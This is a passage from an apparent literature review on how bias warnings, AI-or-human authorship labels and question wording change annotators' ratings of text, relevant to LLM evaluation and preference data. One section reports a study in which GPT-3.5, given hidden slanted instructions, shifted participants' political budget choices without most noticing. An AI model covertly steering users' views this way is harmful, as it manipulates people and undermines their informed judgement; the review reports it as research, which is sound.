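Most participants in those experiments did not realise that the suggestions were biased. A warning may help people resist bias only if they can recognise it. The suggestions also had more influence when people were writing than when they read them as static text, perhaps because writers adopted the views as their own. Annotators who only read a response may therefore find it easier to act on a warning.

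### Noticing the slant without a warning

Recognising bias may not be enough, either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants did not know the model might be biased.

In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four public services, first alone and then after discussing their plan with the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

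Afterwards, 54% of the participants who had used a slanted model correctly identified it as biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the model influenced people who noticed the slant and people who did not. In some comparisons, participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI than most people were less influenced.

Awareness of bias may still help. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the slant. If the model pushed its view harder, its bias would be easier to recognise, but it might also be more persuasive, which could hide a protective effect of noticing. People may also have recognised the bias only after accepting some of the arguments, or when the researchers asked about it. A warning comes earlier, so people can read the arguments with it in mind.

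### Slanted answers and quality ratings

A bias label could lower a response's overall quality score by making the response seem more slanted, provided that annotators think slanted responses are worse. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected evidence on whether people think this. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, who compared political answers written by 24 models on 30 topics. Participants didn't know which model had written each answer, so model names could not have affected their judgements.

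Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that people saw as unslanted. Partisans rated answers favouring their own side higher than other people did, but still preferred unslanted ones. Labelling a response as left-leaning might therefore lower a Republican's rating more than a Democrat's.

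The association could also run the other way, because someone who thinks an answer is poor may be more likely to call it slanted (a halo effect). The researchers have somewhat better evidence from answers that models gave when instructed to be neutral. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people found these answers less biased and of higher quality.

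The instruction changed how complete the answers were as well as their slant. A neutral answer about the death penalty presented strong arguments from both sides and acknowledged uncertainty, while a slanted one left out victims' families and the question of deterrence. People may have given the neutral answer a higher score because it was more complete. In either case, the results concern differences between texts, so they do not show that annotators would lower the score of a balanced answer because of a label.

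DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings made people more likely to see the model as biased. Warning Democrats about a right-wing bias reduced persuasion even though Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all models leaned left. The reduction was numerically larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .40).

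### From live conversations to fixed texts

Annotators usually score a response that already exists, so a label can change only their opinion of it. In a live conversation, a warning can also change what the model writes. Participants who had read the strong warning argued more, and GPT-4.1 replied to their arguments, so they rated different conversations from the ones the control group rated.

Because of this, the 0.31 drop in rated persuasiveness could be larger or smaller than the drop to expect in annotation. Suppose pushing back led the model to give more specific answers, which raised ratings by 0.10 standard deviations. The warning's direct effect would then be a drop of 0.41. If pushing back instead made the model repeat itself and lowered ratings by 0.10, the direct effect would be a drop of 0.21.

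Researchers could separate the two effects with existing data, because DiGiuseppe and Robison have made the transcripts public. New annotators could be randomly assigned to read a warning or no warning before rating conversations from the control group. Because everyone would judge the same texts, any average difference beyond chance would be a label effect. Asking these annotators for an overall quality score would bring the test close to the missing experiment.

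Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, studied a related kind of label, a description of how capable a model is. In their study, 162 people each read a page that described one of six models accurately, as stronger than it was, or as weaker than it was, and then completed three tasks with that model. Before using the model, people who read an overstated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read an understated one. The gap was smaller after the tasks but still present.

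The descriptions also affected how people worked. When inventing humorous acronyms, participants who thought they had a weaker model sent fewer, longer and more collaborative messages. Those who thought they had a stronger one submitted acronyms closer to the model's own wording. GPT-5 scored the quality of the finished work, which depended on the actual model. The description had no noticeable effect on quality, although with 54 people per group the experiment could have missed a small difference.

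According to Morabito and colleagues' account of the procedure, participants gave their first ratings before they saw the description. If that account is correct, the description cannot have caused the initial gap, although Morabito and colleagues treat those ratings as a response to it. They also argue that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure expectations. That is a risk when voters know which model they are judging, but much less so on sites that hide the names until after the vote.

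A political label may also have a smaller average effect in annotation than in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, because they warned each participant of a bias opposed to that participant's party. An evaluator who labels a response "left-leaning" would normally show the same label to every annotator. If half the annotators lowered their ratings by 0.31 standard deviations and the rest did not react, the average drop would be about 0.16.

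Repetition could make the effect larger. Participants in these experiments read one warning before a whole conversation, but an annotator might see a label with every response. That would make the label harder to forget and could strengthen any demand effect.

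## Experiments that label text as written by AI or by a person

In experiments with authorship labels, everyone reads the same fixed text and only the label differs, which avoids a problem that complicates the chatbot studies. These experiments are the largest body of research on how labels change ratings of identical text. People usually rate a text a little lower when they think an AI system wrote it. The gap was 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations in the experiments below that showed one text at a time and did not name a famous author, and a study with a modest sample can easily miss a gap that small. Some of the authorship experiments asked for something close to an overall quality score, but none of their labels made a claim about bias.

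### True and swapped labels on the same passages

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells one trivial story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. They showed 556 crowdworkers five pairs each, with one passage by Queneau and one by GPT-4 in each pair, and asked which passage better captured a named style, such as Cockney or science fiction.

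The researchers randomly assigned people to see no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Thirteen language models also judged the pairs.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage (95% interval) | Models choosing GPT-4's passage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% (52.1 to 58.5) | 49.4% (46.5 to 52.3) |
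| Correct | 47.8% (44.6 to 51.0) | 29.8% (27.1 to 32.4) |
| Swapped | 61.5% (58.4 to 64.6) | 64.1% (61.3 to 66.8) |

Among people, the label effect, measured as the difference between swapped and correct labels, was 13.7 percentage points. At least one choice in eight therefore depended on who readers thought had written the passages. The intervals were calculated as if every choice were independent, although each person made five. Even if each person's five choices counted as one, the effect would be more than two and a half standard errors.

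The Bradley–Terry formula can separate the effect of the label from that of the text. If GPT-4's passages have an advantage *t* from their wording, and whichever passage is labeled as human-written has an advantage λ from that label, then GPT-4's net advantage is *t* − λ with correct labels and *t* + λ with swapped ones. The percentages give *t* = 0.19 and λ = 0.28, or 33 and 48 points on the 400-point scale that leaderboards use. The label therefore had a larger effect than the average difference between GPT-4's passages and the human-written ones.

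With *t* = 0.19, the formula predicts that readers who saw no labels would choose GPT-4's passage 54.7% of the time, close to the actual 55.3%. Readers apparently kept their mild preference for GPT-4's wording when labels were shown and added a preference for the human label. They also decided faster with labels, in about 90 seconds instead of 116, possibly because they used the labels as a shortcut.

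The human label named a published author and his translator, so part of the effect on participants could come from literary prestige. About 69% of participants had never heard of the book, and the effect remained when Haverals and Martin left out those who knew it. But a reader who has never heard of Queneau can still guess that a translated author is a serious writer. The researchers tried more neutral labels, "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", only on the models. Participants judged which passage fitted a style, so the 13.7 points do not translate directly into an overall quality score.

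Results for individual styles are much less certain. Each style had about 31 people per label, so the standard error of the label effect is roughly 12 percentage points. One style was the lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter. Queneau's passage, in Wright's translation, contains no letter "e", while GPT-4's contains nine. People chose GPT-4's version 38.7% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 18.2% when it was labeled as human-written.

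Haverals and Martin interpret this as a sign that people held firmly to the rule. But a reader who cared only about the rule would make the same choice under either label. The reversal may be due to chance, since only 64 people judged that pair with labels.

### People and models on the same task

The models' label effect was 34.3 points, two and a half times the human effect. On the 400-point scale, the human label gave a text an advantage of about 125 points with the models and 48 with people. All 13 models showed a larger effect than the human average, although the smallest, Llama 4 Maverick's, was not far above it.

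In the Cockney exercise, Wright's translation imitates the accent with heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4's version mostly adds slang words such as "geezer". The models chose GPT-4's version 23.1% of the time with correct labels and 89.7% of the time with swapped labels, a change of 66.6 points. The same swap changed people's choices by 11.6 points. In the lipogram exercise, people chose the faulty version less often when it was labelled as human-written, but the models chose it 35 points more often.

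This comparison is fairer than most because people and models saw the same passages, labels and instructions, although only the models had to explain each choice briefly. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The label effect in models was about the same size with the neutral labels and with labels that credited "an award-winning AI" and an unnamed human, so Queneau's reputation was not the main cause, at least for the models.

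Haverals and Martin suggest that models may have learned to favour human work from the human preferences used to train them, but they did not test this. An experiment that finds a label effect in model judges is poor evidence of how large the effect is in people.

### How much the label counts against the text

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) provides the clearest comparison, on an absolute scale, between the effect of a label and the effect of the text. The study used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. The researchers chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human-sounding, to limit obvious differences in style.

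Each participant rated five texts, all with the same label. The researchers measured overall quality by asking participants how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they would be satisfied to receive the advice. Because the researchers assigned labels independently of the true author, they could estimate the effect of the label separately from the effect of the true author.

| Actual author | Label | Quality, first experiment | Quality, second experiment |
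|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| Human | None | 3.60 | – |
| Human | AI | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| AI | Human | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| AI | None | 4.08 | – |
| AI | AI | 3.91 | 3.95 |

In the first experiment, which had a final sample of 641 people, the label effect did not meet the researchers' strict threshold of p < .01 (p = .038). Texts labeled as AI-written still had the lowest average rating for both kinds of text. Of the original participants, 31% could not correctly recall what they had been told about the authors, so Festor and colleagues suspected that the labels had been too easy to overlook.

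Excluding those participants may also have left groups that differed in more than the label they saw. The final groups had 218 people with the human label, 268 with the AI label and 155 with no label. If the groups started out equal in size, the researchers removed about half of the no-label group but only one person in seven from the AI-label group.

For the second experiment, the researchers dropped the no-label group and repeated the label on every page, with a picture of a person or a robot. Among the 500 people in the final sample, the average quality rating was 3.91 with the human label and 3.60 with the AI label (d = 0.26, 99% interval 0.13 to 0.42). Cohen's *d* measures the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The actual author made about twice as much difference as the label, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.05 and human advice 3.46 (d = 0.53, 99% interval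 0.39 to 0.68).

The label did not reverse the ranking. GPT-4's advice still scored higher than human advice when both were labeled correctly (3.95 versus 3.67). But an evaluator who used correct labels would have found a gap of only 0.28 points, about half the gap between the texts when averaged over both labels.

That ratio depends on how different the texts are. Readers in Haverals and Martin's experiment had only a slight preference between the passages, so the label affected their judgments more than the text did. Labels could matter most when evaluators compare closely matched models, which is when they most need accurate scores.

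Ratings also differed far more between raters and between texts than between labels. In the second experiment, after the statistical model accounted for label and author, stable differences between raters explained 25.5% of the remaining variation in quality ratings, and differences between texts explained 18.1%. By comparison, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between two groups of equal size explains less than 2% of the variation.

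Participants also rated whether the author seemed to recognise the friend's feelings, to have similar emotions or experiences, and to want to help. The AI label reliably lowered only the rating for similar emotions or experiences, from 3.41 to 3.08. Whether a person or an AI had actually written the advice made no reliable difference to that rating. This part of the label effect looks more like a use of the information than a mistake, because someone told that an AI wrote the advice has good reason to doubt that the author has been through a break-up.

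The other two criterion ratings also fell by about 0.2 points each, but neither drop passed the threshold. A weak halo effect could produce that pattern. Festor and colleagues conclude that their work gives only limited support for a bias against AI-labelled text. That conclusion fits the empathy ratings, but their better-controlled second experiment showed a clear effect on overall quality.

### Short stories with no reliable difference

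*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for AI labels on fiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two summer stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one. Some saw the line "Author: J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", others saw a line that named Claude, and the rest saw no author. Participants rated the story from 1 to 7 on creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend it.

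| Label | People | Average of the four ratings | Estimated writing time (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 77 | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| AI | 83 | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| None | 94 | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The differences in ratings could easily be due to chance (p = .27). The unlabelled stories scored lowest, although Todasco and Cesare had expected them to score between the other two groups. Readers may like to see any author's name, since the unlabelled version left out the whole author line, or the result could be noise.

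The result is consistent with the advice study. The 0.20-point gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the 0.26 that Festor and colleagues found. An experiment with about 80 people per label has just over a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.26. It would need about 230 people per label, each rating one text, to have an 80% chance.

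Readers thought the story had taken about 23 times as long to write when it carried the human label, so they clearly noticed the labels. People who guessed a longer writing time also enjoyed the story more, even among those who thought Claude had written it (a correlation of 0.37 on a logarithmic scale of time). Todasco and Cesare relate this to the effort heuristic, the tendency to judge work as better when it seems to have taken more effort. But the same people gave both answers, so enjoying the story may have led them to assume the author worked hard on it.

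An average can also hide differences between readers. Those with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as Claude's than one labelled as J. Taylor's, while AI enthusiasts showed no gap (p = .006 for the difference in pattern). An evaluator whose annotators mostly like AI might therefore find that the label doesn't lower scores, even if it would in the wider population.

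As in the advice study, the researchers excluded people who could not recall the label, which removed 43 of the 300 recruits. Among those who read one of the stories, *Firefly Summer*, with the human label, 27% failed this check, compared with 12% of everyone else. Some of those who failed in that group may have remembered the label but not believed it. If so, removing them left a group unusually willing to accept that a person had written the story.

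### Two identical answers side by side

The human check in *Inside the Unfair Judge* produced an even clearer null result, but its design could have hidden a label effect. Three computer science graduate students compared answers to benchmark questions with copies that had a marker added. For each of four kinds of marker, they rated 250 pairs on a scale from 1 (the marked copy was much worse) to 5 (the marked copy was much better), where 3 meant the two were equivalent.

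| Kind of marker | Example of an unfavourable marker | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Only 19% of previous reviewers rated the answer highly | 2.97 |
| Evidence | No cited source supports the claims | 2.96 |
| Author's identity | A known extremist provided the answer | 2.98 |
| Revision | The answer is raw AI output that no human has reviewed | 2.99 |

All the averages are within 0.04 points of "equivalent". The last marker is the closest to an authorship label. The researchers left out markers that named a particular model as the source, such as "GPT-2", so they did not test the usual kind of authorship label.

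An annotator who sees the same answer with and without a note about reviewers can tell that the answer's wording is identical. A careful annotator who is asked whether the marked copy is worse will say no, because the note does not change the reasoning above it. An annotator who sees only the marked copy has nothing to compare it with, and may give it a 3 without knowing that they would have given the unmarked copy a 4.

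The scoring model from earlier makes the problem more precise. The difference between the scores of two copies, A (marked) and B (unmarked), is

S_A − S_B = Σ w_k (x_kA − x_kB) + ℓ + (e_A − e_B).

The annotator's baseline *b* cancels because one person judges both copies. If the annotator perceives the words the same way in both copies, every x_kA equals x_kB, and the whole sum cancels too. Only the label shift ℓ and the noise remain, and the annotator can deliberately keep ℓ at zero to be consistent.

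Suppose the note about raw AI output makes an annotator check the figures in the rent-control summary and find the wrong one. The mistake is in both copies, so the annotator lowers both scores and still rates the copies "equivalent". If separate groups had each seen one copy, only the group with the note would have had this reason to check the figures. Showing identical texts side by side therefore cannot detect a label's effect on ratings when the label works by changing how closely people read.

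This explanation is an inference from the design, because the researchers did not compare the two displays. The display could also have had the opposite effect, since annotators might think they ought to penalise a marker that is the only visible difference between two answers. The averages close to 3 suggest that these three annotators did not do this.

A label effect can still appear when readers compare passages in pairs, as Haverals and Martin's experiment shows. Their readers compared different passages, so they could not dismiss the question by noticing that the words were the same. The two passages in each pair also had opposite labels, which gave one passage an advantage instead of affecting both equally.

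Three annotators are too few to represent people in general, however many pairs they rate. The narrow statistical uncertainty in *Inside the Unfair Judge* covers variation among answers, not among possible raters. The description of the check also does not specify whether the rated copies carried only unfavourable markers. If favourable markers were included, their effects could have cancelled out those of the unfavourable ones.

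The AI judge in the same study reacted much more strongly than people did, but it had a different task, scoring single answers from 1 to 10. The difference may therefore be partly due to how the answers were displayed. The larger reactions also came from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores fell by an average of 0.85 points across all the unfavourable cues, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4.1. The style exercises provide better evidence that models react more strongly than people.

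### What readers assume when there is no label

Readers without a label can still guess who wrote a text. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which people rated ten poems, five by human poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5. One group thought named poets had written all ten, another thought an AI program had, and a third group of 230 people received no information about the author.

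The group that saw poets' names rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point quality scale than the group that saw the AI label (95% interval about 0.63 to 0.99), a much larger effect than in the advice or fiction studies. As with Queneau, the human label named a poet, so it conveyed reputation as well as human authorship.

The unlabelled group rated each poem and then guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. They were right 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Yet they had rated the poems they took to be human 0.89 points higher than the ones they took to be AI-written, after adjustment for differences between the poems and between the readers. The labels produced a gap of about the same size.

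This does not prove that the guesses affected the ratings. Chen and colleagues point out that people may treat their enjoyment of a poem as evidence that a person wrote it. For each extra point in a poem's rating, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person wrote it. Enjoying a poem could lead readers to guess that a person wrote it, privately making that guess could increase their enjoyment, or some quality of the poem could cause both.

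A group without labels does not show how people rate texts when they have no beliefs about the author. If most readers already assume that a person wrote a text, a human label will change the score little and an AI label will lower it. If they assume that an AI system wrote it, an AI label may change the score little and a human label may raise it. The first advice experiment fits the first pattern, since scores without a label were close to those with a human label. In the style exercises, the correct and swapped labels moved choices by similar amounts in opposite directions.

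Labelling text as human-written can also raise readers' opinion of the author. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) collected 58 favourable comments from readers who had learned that AI wrote none of the text. One reader reported giving a high rating because writing without AI made the author seem intelligent and sincere. These comments show that some readers consciously reward human authorship, but they do not measure how much the label changes the average rating.

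### What predicts a label effect

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single feature explains their results. The table includes only people who saw a label saying that a person or an AI wrote the text, and shows how much better texts did when the label said a person wrote them.

| Material | People | Human author named in the label | Advantage of the human label | Share of the scale's full range |
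|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style exercises, in pairs | 370 | Queneau | 13.7 percentage points in choices | – |
| Advice, first experiment | 486 | None | 0.17 points | 4% |
| Advice, second experiment | 500 | None | 0.31 points | 8% |
| Short stories | 160 | J. Taylor (invented) | 0.20 points | 3% |
| Poems | 466 | Known poets | 0.81 points | 14% |

Differences in sample size explain much of the apparent disagreement over whether a penalty exists. The two results that were not statistically reliable were also penalties, each of about 0.15 standard deviations, so they are not evidence that labels have no effect.

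Reputation may explain why the gaps differ in size, since the largest gap on a rating scale comes from the study that named known poets. But ratings of poems may also depend more on who seems to be speaking than ratings of advice do. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving readers the same poems labeled as the work of a famous poet, an unknown person or an AI system.

The effect of an authorship label depends on genre less predictably than one might expect. Festor and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people described a painful experience of their own and received a reply. Participants found the reply less empathetic, or felt less heard, when they thought AI had written it. People who want sympathy may care more about who wrote a reply than crowdworkers do when they rate advice to a stranger. In another study that Festor and colleagues cite, however, readers found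 human stories more empathetic than AI ones regardless of who they thought had written them.

Whether readers notice and believe a label also matters. When Festor and colleagues made their labels more prominent, the share of people who failed the recall check fell from 31% to 17%, and the label effect rose from 0.17 to 0.31 points. The larger effect is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. The recall questions measured whether people remembered the label, not whether they believed it. Some readers may have doubted the AI labels on the advice in particular, because the researchers had picked texts that sounded human.

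### From authorship labels to bias labels

These experiments show that a short statement about a text can change how people rate it, even when the words stay the same. As a rough estimate, a plain label that names no famous author moves average scores by a few per cent of the scale. This is less than the difference between a good and a mediocre response, but enough to change the order of two similar ones.

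A bias label could have a larger effect than an AI label because it names a fault. Readers who like AI may not rate a text lower because of an AI label, but few people regard bias as a merit. In the advice study, the AI label lowered the rating for shared emotions most, which was the aspect the label was most informative about. This suggests that a bias label would lower ratings of balance and fairness most.

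On the other hand, readers can check a claim of bias against the text. Someone who reads "This text is biased" above an even-handed summary can see that the claim is doubtful. This may be why the left–right labels on news articles had little consistent effect on perceived bias. Readers have little way of checking who wrote a text, as the guesses about the poems show, so they have little reason to reject an authorship label.

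Authorship labels and bias labels would also work differently in ordinary annotation. People who rate language model outputs usually know that a model wrote everything they see, so they would learn nothing new from an AI label. Any dislike of AI writing would lower all the scores alike, unless the evaluator mixed in human reference texts and identified them. A bias label could single out one response, and annotators' politics might predict their reaction to it better than their opinion of AI would.

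## Studies of question wording and task instructions in annotation

Annotators' answers depend on the wording and presentation of a task as well as on what annotators are told about the author. In the experiments below, changes to the instructions, the screen layout or the question altered how often people called tweets offensive or hateful, and which of two paths in a simple game they preferred. None of the experiments collected overall quality scores. Researchers disagree about whether these differences in answers are errors because they disagree about whose standard annotators should apply.

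### Dialect and race in the instructions

An early experiment gave annotators a label and advice on how to use it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied why automatic filters so often flag African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Perspective, a widely used filter, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, although speakers of the dialect consider the first sentence harmless. The problem began with the annotations. A classifier trained on one popular set of annotated tweets flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

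The researchers suspected that annotators had not recognised the dialect. They collected new ratings of 1,351 tweets using three versions of the task. Five crowdworkers rated each tweet in each version. The control version showed only the tweet. The second added the dialect that an AI system had detected, and the third added the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The workers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to two questions. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

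| Information shown | Workers | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 143 | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 81 | 18.0% | 30.1% |

With "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average answer to the second question fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when workers saw either the dialect label or the likely race. The average answer to the first question fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when workers saw the likely race. It fell less with the dialect label, and that drop was not reliable.

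The workers saw both a label and instructions explaining that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority", so they may have been following this advice rather than reacting to the dialect or race. A version with the label but no advice could have separated these two explanations. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

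The p-values for the reliable differences are all far below .001, but they probably overstate the evidence, because each worker rated dozens of tweets on average and the paper does not mention adjusting for this. The paper also does not report assigning workers to the three versions at random.

The choice of question affected the answers more than the labels did. In the control version, the share of "yes" answers was 15.6 percentage points higher when the question was about anyone than when it was about the worker. The labels lowered the second column by 9.4 and 12.4 points. The two questions are about different people, so the gap between them is not an error. But an evaluator who asks only "Is this offensive?" leaves each annotator to decide which of the two questions to answer.

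### One screen or two

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of an annotation task and kept the definitions the same. They randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to five versions of the task, which was to mark tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In every version, three annotators labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

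| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

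The highest rate of hate speech labels was a quarter above the lowest. Workers used the "hate speech" and "offensive language" labels least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. A worker who had ticked "offensive language" on that screen could move on without thinking about hate speech, while separate screens required an answer to each question.

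Workers who went through all the tweets twice used a label less often if it came in the second round. Fatigue may explain this. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, also found that annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as a task went on.

The order of the two screens for a single tweet mattered much less. Kern and colleagues report a reliable difference in hate speech between the two orders (t = 5.93), but it is only 1.4 percentage points. A simple comparison of the percentages gives a t of about 2, even if every judgement counts as independent, so the difference may well be due to chance.

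Evaluators cannot correct for layout with a fixed adjustment. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, moving from one screen to two lowered the share of tweets marked as offensive from 40.0% to 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order of the screens. In the larger experiment, the same change raised the share by about seven percentage points. Different tweets, annotators or answer options could have caused the reversal.

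Kern and colleagues then trained copies of BERT, a very small language model by current standards, on the labels from each layout and tested them on 750 other tweets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on tweets with and without a given label. For offensive language, balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2% for models trained on single-screen labels to 80.2% for the best layout. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

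These differences are modest, and models did not predict labels from their own layout better than labels from other layouts, which they should have done if each layout had led annotators to apply a distinct standard. The researchers also ran each version only once, with different annotators for each, so some of the variation between models may come from the choice of annotators.

In 2023, Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether large language models, like people, are sensitive to the structure of a task. *Multi-Crit* later found that its AI judges were, since they answered differently when they judged all the criteria in one pass. That result does not show whether people or models are more sensitive.

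The effort an answer requires can also affect which errors annotators report. In another experiment that Beck describes, people checked suggested labels that they thought an AI system had produced. They were less likely to correct a suggestion when they had to supply the right value to report an error. A checklist that requires an explanation for every error might therefore collect fewer errors than one that requires only a tick, and it might lower overall scores less. People who were more sceptical of AI also checked the suggestions more accurately, though this does not show that making annotators sceptical would improve their accuracy.

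### Changing people's choices to fit a formula

Developers who train a reward model on human preferences must assume a formula that connects what people value to what they choose. If the formula is wrong, the reward model learns the wrong values. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to solve this by changing people's choices to fit the formula.

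Participants in the study judged paths in a simple game instead of judging text. In the game, a vehicle moves across a grid, losing 1 point for each move and gaining 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short paths that began in the same place. Because everyone learned the same scoring system, the researchers could change how people made their choices without changing what counted as a good outcome.

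The formulas all have the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a value *u* for each path in place of a system's strength, but they define that value differently. In the partial return model, *u* is the number of points collected along the path. In the regret model, it is the negative of the regret,

regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)],

where V*(s_t) is the most points a player could expect to gain from position s_t onwards, and Q*(s_t, a_t) is what the player could expect after making the move a_t and then playing perfectly. Every move that wastes points adds to the regret.

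Suppose the goal is five moves away and one coin is nearby. Path A picks up the coin in three moves but ends six moves from the goal. Path B takes three moves straight towards the goal and stops two moves short. A has collected −3 + 1 = −2 points and B has collected −3, so A has the higher partial return. With perfect play from there, A would finish with −2 − 6 + 50 = 42 points and B with −3 − 2 + 50 = 45, the best possible total. A's regret is 3 and B's is 0, so the regret model ranks B higher.

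A third model, change in expected return, adds the points collected to the change in the player's prospects. It is equivalent to the regret model unless the game involves luck, so the researchers tested it in a version of the game where tunnels send the vehicle to a random exit.

| Change to the task | Target model | People with the change / without | Choices closer to the target model? |
|---|---|---|---|
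| Show each path's partial return | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < .01) |
| Show each path's regret | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < .01) |
| Train people in the same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < .01) |
| Train people in the same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < .01) |
| Train people in a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < .01) |
| Train people in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
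| Ask "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < .05) |
| Ask "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not reliably |
| Ask the same question in the game with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not reliably |
| Ask "Which path do you prefer to start with?" in the game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not reliably |

Showing people the numbers worked even though nobody told them to use them. Developers could not do this in practice because they would need to know what an annotator values before asking. Training is more practical, but the effect of training people to calculate regret did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the calculation tired people out. Untrained participants' choices were also already fairly close to the regret model, leaving less room for improvement.

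The reworded questions had the weakest effects. The researchers tried three alternatives to the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", and only the one about immediate outcomes reliably moved choices towards its target. The question about which path to start with also had a reliable effect (p < .05), but towards the regret model instead of the intended one. An evaluator who rewords a question may therefore change the answers in an unexpected way.

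These results are fragile because each version had only nine or ten participants. The statistical tests compared individual choices, and each person made many, so one or two unusual participants could have produced an apparent effect. Choices that fit the formula also did not guarantee better training. People trained to count points in the same game followed the partial return model more closely, but a system that learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness of the partial return model.

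The results are little help in predicting how much a new question would change ratings of a summary, because most language model training uses single responses, for which the differences between these formulas largely disappear. But the experiments show that "Which do you prefer?" is not neutral, since it leaves people to decide whether to judge the outcome so far or the quality of the decisions. A question about a chatbot's answer may similarly leave them to choose between judging its conclusion and judging its reasoning.

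### Inconsistent annotators and reworded requests

Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic problem that annotators may have no stable preference for a question to measure. One person in PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Most of the paper's evidence comes from existing datasets like PRISM, in which nobody varied the instructions.

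Their most striking result uses PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / average variance in random sets of the annotator's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. When the researchers removed annotators with high ratios, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

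The researchers simulated panels of five annotators. The verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper does not make clear how the 18.6% was calculated. It could be 17 of about 91 requests, or the combined 28 of about 150. Verdicts on requests rated near the cut-off of 50 could also change with almost any new panel. The paper does not report a comparison with annotators removed at random, which would have shown how often that happens.

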